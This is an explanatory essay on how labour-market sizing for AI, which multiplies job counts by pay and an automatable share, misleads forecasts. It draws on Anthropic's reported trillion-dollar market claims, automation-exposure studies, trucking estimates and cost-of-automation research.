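# Why counting automatable jobs misleads forecasts of how much labour AI will replace

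## The calculation and what it is used to claim

Estimates of how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) could take over often begin with a count of jobs. An estimator multiplies the number of people in an occupation by their average yearly pay and by the share of their work that a machine could do. Across a whole economy, the result runs into trillions of dollars a year. Companies that sell AI present such figures to investors as the size of their market, and other people read them as a measure of the jobs at risk.

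The method is popular partly because it is easy. Governments publish job counts and pay, so only the estimate of what can be automated calls for much judgement. But the calculation leaves out what the machine costs, the years firms take to adopt it, the price a seller can charge, and the extra work people buy once it gets cheaper. Forecasters made broadly similar large projections for industrial robots, the expert systems of the 1980s (programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists) and self-driving vehicles, and the method can be checked against what buyers then did.

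### Market claims from Uber to Anthropic

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. That figure exceeds China's gross domestic product, roughly equals that of the United States, and is a quarter of the world's $120 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion*).

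A total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every sale it could conceivably make. Start-ups include one in their pitches to venture capital firms, and companies close to an IPO use one to help justify a valuation much higher than their current sales suggest. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

A software company would normally estimate its market by adding up what customers spend on a product category, such as cloud computing or AI subscriptions. Anthropic, by the *Journal*'s account, counted all the work that AI models could complete, including legal work, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work. Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Nolan that older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them outright. In his view, if a model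 can write code or draft a legal document from start to finish, the market for it is the labour market for that kind of output.

The number had grown by the time Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a public share sale, dated 26 October. According to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1, Part 2* (2026), its first pages value the work of the world's knowledge workers in 2025 at more than $40 trillion and describe the company's opportunity as expanding that total. On Parekh's reading, the $40 trillion is the value of work that people did, but a less careful PYMNTS headline on the day of the filing, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), called it a market. By November the shares were trading on the Nasdaq, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires,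 reports say* (2026).

Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, describes Anthropic as the latest in a line of companies to cite a very large market when offering shares. The ride-hailing company Uber cited $6 trillion in 2019. It valued all the miles that people travel worldwide in personal cars and on public transport, including the miles they drive themselves, for which nobody collects a fare. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, cited $28.5 trillion in its June 2026 prospectus. Much of that probably has little to do with rockets, since bankers put the market for xAI, the AI business inside SpaceX, at $22 trillion.

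Venture investors have done the same for the start-ups they back, with figures of $5.5 trillion to $6 trillion for white-collar services. The founders, bankers and early investors who make these estimates all gain if buyers of the shares believe the market is large, and they lose little if the estimate is ten times too high. That doesn't make the numbers false, but it is a reason to look at how people calculate them.

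### The formula

Written out, the calculation is

N × w × s

where N is the number of jobs in an occupation, w is yearly pay per job, and s is the compatible share: the fraction of a job's working hours spent on tasks a machine could technically do. To cover several occupations, the estimator works out the product for each and adds the results. The name used from here on for this procedure is job-count arithmetic.

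Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers who each earn $60,000 a year, so their total pay is $60 billion. If 60 per cent of their hours go on tasks a machine could do, then s is 0.6, and a seller of the machine would describe $60 billion × 0.6, or $36 billion, as "addressable".

At a compatible share of 60 per cent, a market of $30 trillion requires $50 trillion of pay, which is more than 40 per cent of everything the world produces in a year. An estimator can reach $30 trillion from a smaller payroll only by raising the compatible share. The $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus, as Parekh relates it, is the value of all knowledge work, including any part that no model can yet do. No compatible share has been applied to it, so it corresponds to the $60 billion in the invented occupation, not the $36 billion.

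Of the three inputs, s is the least reliable. Official statistics supply N and w, but the compatible share comes from a person's judgement or a model's estimate of which tasks a machine could handle. Any error in s changes the market estimate by the same proportion. Multiplying pay by a share of hours also assumes that every hour of the job is paid at the same rate. If the compatible hours are the routine ones, and employers pay well mainly for the rest, then the machine's 60 per cent of the hours accounts for less than 60 per cent of the pay.

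The definition also includes the word "technically", so a task counts as compatible if a machine could do it, whether or not any employer would save money that way.

Researchers also publish exposure scores, which estimators are often tempted to use as s. An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could technically do or speed up, and it does not predict use. Unlike the compatible share, it includes work that AI can only speed up. For example, the job of an editor who works twice as fast with an AI tool but still has to read every line might score high on exposure, while the hours that could go to a machine working alone might be close to none. Using the exposure score as s would count the editor's whole assisted day as work a machine could do alone.

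### Counting up from jobs and down from sales

Job-count arithmetic builds up an estimate of a market from jobs and wages. The alternative is to start with an existing market and estimate what share of it AI could take. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst, who pointed out that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. An analyst who started with that figure would ask what fraction of the spending could plausibly move to AI products, then what fraction of that one company could win, and the estimate would shrink at each step.

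Anthropic's reported starting point of $30 trillion is 20 times Bajarin's. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* reports that the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined sales of about $2.4 trillion last year, roughly a twelfth of the claimed market.

The software figure counts money that customers already pay to vendors, so the only open question is which vendor gets it. Nearly every dollar in the job count goes from an employer to an employee, so Vested Finance calls the $30 trillion closer to a payroll than to a market. Treating it as a market assumes that employers would stop paying employees and pay a vendor the same amount instead.

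The same sales target can look ambitious or modest depending on the base it is measured against. According to Nolan, Anthropic reportedly hopes to be selling almost $200 billion a year by 2030. That is about 13 per cent of the world's enterprise software spending outside China, a very large share for one company in a crowded field, but under 1 per cent of $30 trillion.

Counting down has its own serious weakness for a new kind of product, however, because existing sales show only what customers buy at present prices from present sellers. If Brunicki is right that models can do whole pieces of work, then software budgets are the wrong limit, because customers would also draw on what they now spend on staff and outside firms. The dispute over Uber's market was similarly about whether past taxi fares were a sensible base. A job count can therefore be a reasonable place to begin, because it measures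 spending that AI might reach and that software statistics leave out.

### The case for the figure

Most people who defend these numbers do not defend them as predictions. Vested Finance describes a TAM as "a ceiling, not a forecast", the most a company could earn if it won every customer. On this view, anyone who objects that Anthropic will never collect $30 trillion has misunderstood the term.

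Brunicki's defence is different. He told Nolan that professional investors treat the TAM less as a literal forecast than as a kind of mission statement, a sign of how ambitious the founders are. To value the company, they build their own cash-flow models, projecting revenue over the next five years or so from the markets it already serves, its contracts and the products it will release soon. If large buyers behave this way, the number does little harm, because the share price depends on those models.

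The early sales figures also support the defenders' case. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, Fried reports, and in the third quarter of 2026 those customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it. Bajarin said of the filing, "We are so early". A firm that spends a thousandth of its budget on a product it uses daily could certainly spend more, but the statistic is not evidence of how much more it will spend on Anthropic.

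Critics have tended to attack the size of the number. Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist*, thought it absurd because annual US output is $32.5 trillion. This objection is weak because Anthropic sells worldwide, so the number should be compared with world output of $120 trillion. A quarter of that is a lot, but it is not impossible as the value of desk work.

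The ceiling defence faces two stronger objections. Small investors may well take the figure at face value, as Brunicki expects, and a public offering sells shares to them, among others. The ceiling is also so high that it rules out almost nothing. Forecasts of $20 billion and $2 trillion a year are both well below $30 trillion, so the ceiling gives an investor almost no help in judging which is closer to the truth.

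"Ceiling" may also be the wrong word. N × w × s is a fair upper limit on the pay that people now receive for work a machine could technically do. It is a less reliable limit on a seller's revenue, because the price of the machine's work need not match the wage, and customers may buy much more of the work once it is cheap. Anthropic talks of expanding the $40 trillion, which implies that the company does not regard that sum as a maximum.

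### From a ceiling to a forecast

Defenders of counting automatable jobs describe the total as an upper limit on how much labour AI could replace. The count is harmless when used that way, but it misleads readers who treat the limit as a starting point for forecasting how much labour AI will replace.

One such step leads from the ceiling to sales. Presenters usually say that the company needs only 1 per cent of the market, and seldom claim all of it. One per cent of $30 trillion is $300 billion a year, 50 per cent more than the sales Anthropic reportedly hopes for by 2030. The percentage usually has no basis, but it sounds so modest that few listeners ask where it came from. A tenth of 1 per cent would sound equally modest and would give $30 billion.

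To get from the ceiling to sales in a given year, a forecaster has to know how much of the compatible work machines can do more cheaply once all costs are counted, and what share of that work firms have handed to machines by then. That share measures diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could gain from it. It can stay low for years even when a technology is capable and profitable, while firms sort out their data, equipment and staff. N × w × s doesn't include a date, so it gives the same figure whether the market arrives in 2028 or 2050.

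The other step converts the ceiling into jobs lost. In the invented occupation, this means dividing the $36 billion by pay of $60,000 and announcing that 600,000 jobs will go. That treats 60 per cent of everybody's hours as all the hours of 60 per cent of the people. But the compatible tasks are spread across a million jobs, each of which also includes tasks that somebody still has to do. Even if employers automated every compatible hour tomorrow, the direct result would be displacement, which means tasks moved from people to machines. Employers might then lay people off, not replace those who leave, or give the same staff other work. For example, a bookkeeper who no longer types in invoices might keep the job and spend the free hours chasing late payments.

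## From job titles to tasks a machine can do

Statistical agencies count workers by job title, but machines take over individual tasks. To estimate the share of jobs that could be automated, researchers split each occupation into tasks, judge whether a machine could do each one, and combine the judgements. Two careful teams using this method on the same workforce can reach estimates that differ by a factor of five.

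### Scoring an occupation

Most studies start with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of large language models by researchers mostly at OpenAI, used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. A casino cashier's tasks include cashing cheques for patrons, and an online merchant's include e-mailing customers to confirm that an order has shipped.

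Raters then judge whether a machine could do each task. They may be AI specialists, people who do the job or, increasingly, language models. The researcher averages the ratings for each occupation, often giving extra weight to the tasks that O\*NET marks as core (Eloundou and colleagues counted them double). An estimator can use that average as s.

The invented occupation has 1,000,000 workers on $60,000 a year. Suppose O\*NET lists four core tasks and two supplemental ones for it, and the raters decide that a machine could do only three of the core tasks. If core tasks count double, the compatible tasks have 6 of the 10 points of weight, so the share is 60 per cent and the "addressable" pay is $36 billion. If all six tasks count equally, the share is 50 per cent and the pay falls to $30 billion. But a compatible share should measure hours, and neither average does. If the three tasks fill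 only a third of the week, the right figure is $20 billion, even though the raters' answers are the same in all three cases.

The ratings are opinions. Eloundou and colleagues labelled many tasks themselves and hired annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The annotators knew the software well but, as the team acknowledges, came from too narrow a range of occupations to be sure about everyone else's work. The team also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks. Its ratings matched the human ones about four-fifths of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, and about two-thirds of the time on the exact label.

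Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) instead asked 1,640 workers to judge how far machines could automate 2,861 tasks from a Polish occupational database, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers then trained a model on them to score all 29,753 tasks in the database, so more than nine in ten of the scores are the model's extrapolations.

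Whether a machine can take over a task also depends on the country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries, asking whether any current technology, AI or otherwise, could feasibly take over part of the work there. The share of tasks rated as exposed ran from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of ratings changed from exposed to unexposed when the model considered local conditions instead of American ones. Applying a US share to workers worldwide therefore counts a lot of work that machines can't take over where it is done. The error is smaller when measured in wages than in jobs, because only 6.7 per cent of ratings changed this way in high-income countries, where wages are much higher.

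### 47 per cent or 9 per cent

The best-known estimate in this field comes from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013). For *The Future of Employment*, they and a group of machine-learning specialists read O\*NET's descriptions and labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about as automatable or not. They called an occupation automatable only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks.

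For the remaining 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne turned to nine O\*NET variables that describe abilities machines lacked at the time, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labelled cases and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They called anything above 0.7 high risk. Those occupations made up 47 per cent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, which Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do in "perhaps a decade or two".

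To test the model, they held back some of the labelled occupations. When given one that the group had marked automatable and one that it had not, the model told them apart about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the experts judged consistently but no evidence that they judged correctly, since nobody could yet check the labels against what happened.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities are not shares of working hours. In the job-count arithmetic, their method amounts to setting s at 1 for every occupation above the line and 0 for every one below it.

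Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the Oxford probabilities but objected to giving everyone with the same job title the same probability. They used an OECD survey in which workers described what they do at work. They estimated how the probability varied with the tasks that American workers reported, then used that relationship to calculate a probability for each worker. They kept the cut-off for high risk at 70 per cent and found that only 9 per cent of US workers were above it, the same as the average for 21 OECD countries.

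Two occupations show why counting by task gives fewer automatable jobs than counting by job title. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent chance of being automatable, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92 per cent chance, but only 4 per cent of these salespeople work without either.

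The cut-off then magnifies the difference. If 100 clerks are in an occupation with an automation probability of 0.98, all 100 count as high risk. If individual scores instead put the 24 who work alone at 0.9 and the other 76 at 0.6, the average falls by about a third, to 0.67, but the number at high risk falls by about three-quarters, to 24. Most of Frey and Osborne's occupations scored near 0 or near 1, whereas many of Arntz and colleagues' workers scored in the middle, just below the cut-off.

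The lower figure is unreliable too. Some of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent is probably a product of the statistics, because a regression's predictions lie closer to the average than the data behind them. BCBC's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) reports that a later OECD working paper, which used finer job categories and covered 32 countries, found 14 per cent of jobs at high risk and another 32 per cent "quite" vulnerable. All three studies rely on the same group's view of what machines could do in 2013.

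Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin (2025), in *How many jobs will AI eliminate?*, point out that the US had 17 million more jobs a decade after Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate. This is evidence against reading the estimate as a forecast of unemployment. It is weaker evidence against the estimate itself, because Frey and Osborne looked only at jobs that existed in 2010 and did not try to predict total employment. A growing population and new occupations can raise total employment while old jobs disappear.

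People still misread estimates of risk as forecasts of job losses. In 2025 the Society for Human Resource Management estimated that 12.6 per cent of US jobs were at high or very high risk of displacement, but it did not forecast losses. The headline on DeRose (2025), *Nearly 20 million jobs are on the chopping block*, presented the estimate as a forecast.

### What an exposure score measures

Eloundou and colleagues assessed single tasks instead of whole occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Raters gave each task one of three labels: no exposure, exposure to a chatbot on its own, or exposure only with extra software built around the model. The team then averaged the labels in three ways, and the human raters' labels gave the following results.

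| What counts as exposed | Average share of an occupation's tasks | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up | 14% | 3% |
| The same, plus half credit for tasks that need extra software | 30% | 19% |
| The same, plus full credit for tasks that need extra software | 46% | 49% |

The same ratings can therefore support a claim that 3 per cent of workers are heavily exposed, or that half are. Eloundou and colleagues preferred the middle row, which gives the usually quoted figure of 19 per cent.

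None of the rows gives a compatible share. A tool that exactly halves the time on every exposed task leaves the worker with half of those hours. If tasks take equal time, the bottom row's 46 per cent frees only 23 per cent of the working day, so a seller who put 46 per cent into the formula would double the estimated market. The true saving could be larger, since a task is labelled exposed if the tool at least halves its time.

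The team acknowledged most of these limitations. They make no prediction about when anyone will adopt the technology, they call the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and their measure does not separate tools that help a worker from tools that replace one. They also noticed that barbers had fairly high exposure, an odd result they attributed to not weighting tasks by their importance to the job. The ratings describe models of early 2023, though, and today's much stronger models need less help from extra software, so the top row now probably understates what a model can do alone.

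In *AI and jobs*, a review of exposure studies up to 2025, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call the measures "technologically deterministic" because they ignore the economic, legal and social factors behind adoption. The scores are still correlated with use. Murugan and colleagues weighted the ILO's occupation scores by employment in 141 countries and compared the results with data from AI companies. A country score 0.10 higher on their 0-to-1 scale was associated with about 12 times as much use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person. But the white-collar share of a country's workforce explains 91 per cent of the variation in their index, so the index largely reflects the share of office workers, who could be expected to use chatbots more.

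The link from exposure to unemployment is weaker still. EIG (2025), a US think tank, sorted American workers into five groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Fortune (2025) reported contrary evidence from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that unemployment rose in computer and mathematical jobs, where nearly 80 per cent of workers had adopted AI. But technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, which would also raise unemployment in those jobs. Both sets of figures predate the 2026 models.

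Firms still turn such scores into dollar figures. Cognizant, an IT services company that sells help with AI, estimated in 2026 that AI could disrupt 93 per cent of jobs. It attached a sum of $4.5 trillion to them, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune 500 firm updates AI price tag to $4.5 trillion*.

### How many truck drivers?

Trucking looks like an easy case because the job title names the task. The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* lists 3.7 million US driving jobs as of May 2015. Of these, 1.68 million were drivers of heavy trucks and 827,000 drove light trucks or delivery vans. The rest were bus drivers, taxi drivers and the self-employed. The report lists between 2.2 million and 3.1 million of the jobs as threatened, which works out at 80 to 100 per cent of heavy-truck jobs and 20 to 60 per cent of delivery jobs.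 The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* gives a higher estimate of more than four million jobs lost in a rapid change to self-driving vehicles.

Newspapers tended to report that there were three million truck drivers. Gittleman and Monaco (2019), two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, called that figure too high in *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, a summary of their journal article. The article itself, *Truck-Driving Jobs* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2020), attributes the error to a misreading of the categories in federal statistics. The Institute's table supports them, since it lists only 2.5 million heavy-truck and light-truck drivers combined, excluding the self-employed.

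Gittleman and Monaco's larger correction was to count only long-distance driving, because companies were developing trucks that could drive themselves in some conditions, chiefly on long motorway runs. Only about a quarter of heavy trucks make trips of 201 miles or more, so they put the jobs that automation might reach at about 450,000. The sociologist Steve Viscelli (2018) reached a lower number in *Driverless?* by removing local pickup and delivery work and carriers with specialised equipment from the 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers that earlier studies had counted. According to FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*, that left about 294,000 long-distance drivers most at risk. In *Will Robotic Trucks Be “Sweatshops on Wheels”?*, Viscelli (2020) described a core group of roughly 200,000 drivers who carry full loads 400 to 500 miles at a time.

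Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) gives a total of 3.3 million truck drivers, of whom only about 400,000 do long-haul work. Torc develops self-driving trucks and has a reason to calm drivers' fears, so its low number would deserve less trust if the government economists had not reached a similar one.

The headline count also hides everything truckers do besides driving. Gittleman and Monaco list:

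- checking the vehicle before and during a trip
- securing the cargo
- keeping logs
- dealing with customers

Sensors can detect a low tyre or an unbalanced load, but a person still has to fix it. Viscelli thinks petrol tankers will probably never go driverless, because they cover few miles in a day and need very careful loading and unloading. Even on a long motorway run, somebody has to do the non-driving work, perhaps at a depot at either end, so 450,000 is itself an upper limit on the driving jobs that could be lost.

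Viscelli's 294,000 amounts to a compatible share of 14 per cent of heavy-truck drivers, compared with 80 to 100 per cent in the Institute's table. Assuming the same wage, a seller of driverless trucks could claim a market six or seven times larger by using the Institute's figure.

The low counts also have a weakness, because they depend on what trucks could do at the time. If driverless systems come to handle city streets and loading bays, the excluded jobs will have to be counted. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) rank heavy-truck drivers seventh out of 774 occupations on an index of what robots could do if developers of AI for physical work deliver what they promise. They describe their scores as an upper bound that ignores cost, regulation and the limits of present machines.

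### Tasks that depend on each other

Estimators who add up task shares assume that each task contributes value independently of the others. Eloundou and colleagues recognised that a worker often can't start one task until another is finished, and that if a list of tasks misrepresents how people do a job, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

Economists use O-ring models to describe jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest, so one badly done task can ruin an otherwise good product. The models are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Murugan and colleagues point to two 2026 papers, by Demirer and colleagues and by Gans and Goldfarb, that apply this kind of reasoning to AI. AI can affect two occupations with the same average exposure differently if the exposed tasks come in chains, or if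 poor work on one task lowers the value of the others.

Suppose a consultant's report takes five equally long tasks and is worth $1,000 if all five are perfect. A person does each at a quality of 0.9. Multiplying the five qualities together gives 0.59, so the report is worth $590. If a machine takes over four of the tasks at a quality of 0.99 and the person keeps the fifth, talking to the client, the report is worth $865.

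By the usual count, 80 per cent of the job is now automated. But suppose the machine's quality at the fifth task would be only 0.5. Giving it that task too would cut the report's value to $480, less than when the person did everything. When a person did the other four tasks, having a person rather than the machine do the fifth added $262 to the value of each report. Now that the machine does those four, it adds $384, or 46 per cent more for the same task. The person might also use the time saved to do the fifth task better, and at a quality of 0.98 the report would be worth $941.

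Poor performance on a single task can also make the machine less useful. If its quality on one of its four tasks were 0.6 instead of 0.99, the report would be worth $524, and the employer would do better to leave that task with the person.

The order of the tasks has a similar effect. Suppose a job has six one-hour tasks, three of them compatible, and a person must spend 20 minutes checking the work each time it comes back from the machine. If the three compatible tasks follow one another, the work needs one check and the machine saves 2 hours 40 minutes. If they alternate with human tasks, the work needs three checks and the machine saves 2 hours, although the compatible share is 50 per cent in both cases.

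O-ring reasoning does not imply that workers will keep their jobs or gain from the change. An employer could have one consultant talk to the clients for five reports, and would then need fewer consultants unless clients ordered more reports. Pay depends on how many other people could do the remaining task, so it may rise if a worker is left with the hardest part of the job and fall if anybody can do what is left. Murugan and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson (2025), who argue that the expertise the remaining tasks require may predict wages and employment better than which tasks machines take over.

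The protection can also end abruptly. If the machine's quality at the fifth task rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the report is worth $913 without a person, more than the $865 it was worth with one, and the employer no longer needs the person.

### Models that finish whole assignments

Defenders of the large estimates can reply that if a model can do an assignment from start to finish, as Brunicki argues, no step in the middle still needs a person, and adding up separate task scores may even understate what the model can replace. This is a serious objection, because models now complete much longer pieces of work than the raters of 2023 had in mind.

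Whether this automates whole jobs depends on how much of each job the models can do. Sartor and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that models could complete about half of the tasks within reach of a language model at average human quality or better. If a job consisted of five such tasks, and success on each were independent of the others, the chance that a model could do all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Tasks within a job resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, and it will rise as models improve. Even so, a model that can do half of all tasks can do far fewer than half of all jobs from start to finish.

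An assignment is also smaller than a job. A lawyer who no longer drafts contracts still has to find out what the client wants, decide which contract will serve, and take responsibility for the result. In the O-ring model, a better draft makes those steps more valuable. There is little evidence on such work, because more than 70 per cent of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed tested AI on simple, well-defined tasks. On complex tasks, the results were mixed on whether more skilled or less skilled workers gained more.

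The reply fits junior jobs best, because junior employees often receive complete instructions and hand back finished work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 per cent. In Denmark, researchers found economic effects of less than 1 per cent, although workers there could use the same models.

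## Whether the machine is cheaper than the worker

An employer will normally give a compatible task to a machine only if the machine costs less than the person. Job-count arithmetic therefore needs another term, the profitable share (f), which is the fraction of compatible work that is cheaper to do by machine after counting every cost. Multiplying N × w × s by f gives the pay for the work that employers would save money by automating.

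### The break-even condition

Over a year, automating a task pays if

running cost + yearly share of set-up cost + checking cost + expected cost of errors < labour cost saved

The running cost is the computing bill or the vendor's fee, plus upkeep. The set-up cost covers building or buying the system, connecting it to the firm's records and training the staff, and the employer spreads it over the years the system will last. The checking cost is the pay of whoever reads the machine's work before anyone relies on it. The expected cost of errors is the number of mistakes that checking misses multiplied by the average damage each one does. People make mistakes too, so only the machine's extra errors count, and if the machine is more reliable than the worker it replaces, the difference counts as a saving.

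In the invented occupation, each worker earns $60,000 a year and spends 60 per cent of the time on compatible work, so that work costs $36,000 a year in wages. Suppose a system to do it costs $1 million to set up and lasts five years. Each year, it also costs $2,000 to run, $6,000 to check and $4,000 in errors for each worker whose tasks it takes over. The table compares a firm that employs 200 of these workers with a firm that employs five.

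| Yearly amount | 200 workers | 5 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of set-up cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Checking | $1,200,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost of errors | $800,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost of the machine | $2,600,000 | $260,000 |
| Labour cost saved | $7,200,000 | $180,000 |
| Gain or loss | $4,600,000 gain | $80,000 loss |

The machine is equally capable in both firms, and the small firm loses money only because it spreads the $200,000 over just five workers. Each worker's tasks yield $24,000 a year after costs that rise with the amount of work, so a firm needs at least nine such workers to break even. Economists call this size the minimum viable scale. If a quarter of the occupation works in smaller firms, f is 0.75, and the "addressable" $36 billion falls to $27 billion.

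The same cost comparison applies to installing a factory robot, buying an expert system and meeting the safety requirements for a driverless car.

### Computer vision in 2024

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out how much of the work that one branch of AI could do would be profitable to automate across the American economy. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because engineers had good estimates of what it costs to build. They went through O\*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming that the software might do, such as inspecting items for damage.

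They surveyed people who knew each job about how accurate the work had to be and what it would cost to collect examples for training the software. From the answers they estimated how much data and computing a system would need to be as accurate as a typical worker. They added engineers' pay, at $1,765,000 for a six-month project and $242,840 a year for upkeep, and compared the total over five years with the labour cost of the same work in firms of each size. The labour cost included benefits, which add about 45 cents to every dollar of US wages. Forecasts based on job counts use pay alone, so on this point they understate what a machine could save.

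Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes up about 6 per cent of a baker's duties, so a camera that spotted spoiled food could save roughly $14,000 a year, but its upkeep alone would cost 17 times as much.

Most American firms were in the bakery's position. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of pay, and only 23 per cent of that pay was for work that was cheaper to automate at the prices of the time. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

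Svanberg and colleagues then varied the costs one at a time, for example by cutting engineering to a fifth, and the share worth automating never rose above 33 per cent. Doubling the value of the machine's work raised it to 30 per cent. In a "bare-bones" case, where data and computing were free and a small team did the engineering for $165,000 plus $122,840 a year, the share reached only 49 per cent. Each time the system's price falls by a given proportion, the share worth automating rises by the same number of percentage points.

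Sharing systems between firms made a much larger difference. If a single system did each task for every firm in the country, machines would be cheaper than workers for tasks that account for 88 per cent of the pay for vision work. Sharing within each industry would achieve most of that gain. The team doubted that firms would share systems this widely soon, since a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share their data, and somebody has to sell the service to thousands of customers.

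The 23 per cent figure is less certain than its precision suggests. The engineering costs come from a single case study of a project that forecast demand rather than interpreting images. About 40 per cent of the tasks needed more than 95 per cent accuracy, and the team had no cost data for that level, so it had to extrapolate. But other studies support the finding about scale. *Who Adopts AI?*, which uses Danish data, reports that firm size helps predict both whether a firm uses AI and how widely. Li, Qiu and Thompson (2025), in *AI and Scale*, attribute about three-quarters of the variation in AI's cost advantage across vision tasks to the scale at which firms perform them.

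### Automating part of a task

A cheaper system that does most of a task and leaves a person to finish it is often better for an employer than automating the whole task or none of it.

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for the same 420 or so vision tasks, using a new survey of 3,778 people familiar with the jobs. To find out what accuracy costs, they trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size, training time and difficulty. On a task with two possible answers, a small system saved about 80 per cent of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times larger raised the saving to 91 per cent. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same expansion raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

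Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a simple visual task. A system that saves 80 per cent of the labour costs $30,000 a year, one that saves 91 per cent costs $60,000, and one that needs no human help costs $140,000. Including the remaining labour, the totals are $50,000, $69,000 and $140,000, so the firm spends least by buying the first system and keeping a person for a fifth of the work. If ten such firms, which together pay $1 million for labour, share a system whose cost doesn't rise with use, the totals become $230,000, $150,000 and $140,000, and full automation is the cheapest.

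Li and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy follow the same pattern:

| Who shares a system | Vision pay worth automating | Of which full automation |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% | 95.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this for firms that build their own systems, where partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. The estimates suggest the opposite for shared systems, so the conclusion depends on how common shared systems become.

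Whether a task is worth automating also depends on its difficulty. Researchers found that, at the scale of an industry, nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners was worth automating, because it involves few categories. Zoologists spend 13 per cent of their time on visual tasks, including telling apart hundreds of species, and less than half of that work was worth automating, all of it only partially.

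The single-firm figure is less than half of Svanberg and colleagues' 23 per cent, although the two teams share members and used nearly the same list of tasks. The later study counted only the visual part of each task and modelled difficulty in more detail. A forecaster who uses either number as f should remember that a change of method more than halved the estimate.

### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

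Checking is a large cost of using language models, because an expert may need hours to review a draft that a model produced in minutes. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on 220 realistic professional assignments and estimated how much time experts would save if they asked a model for a draft, reviewed it, and did the work themselves if the draft wasn't good enough.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the same data to calculate the limits of the time saved. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do an assignment and 109 to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39 per cent of the time. If the expert accepts only the preferred drafts and redoes the rest from scratch, the average assignment takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as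 working alone. If failed drafts took no time to fix, the expert would work 3.56 times as fast.

Even if the draft were instant, the upper limit would rise only to 3.7, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing it. That is 27 per cent of the expert's 404 minutes, so a seller who counted all 404 as replaceable labour would overstate the saving even in this best case. The saving also depends on reviewers catching the mistakes, which GDPval assumes they always do.

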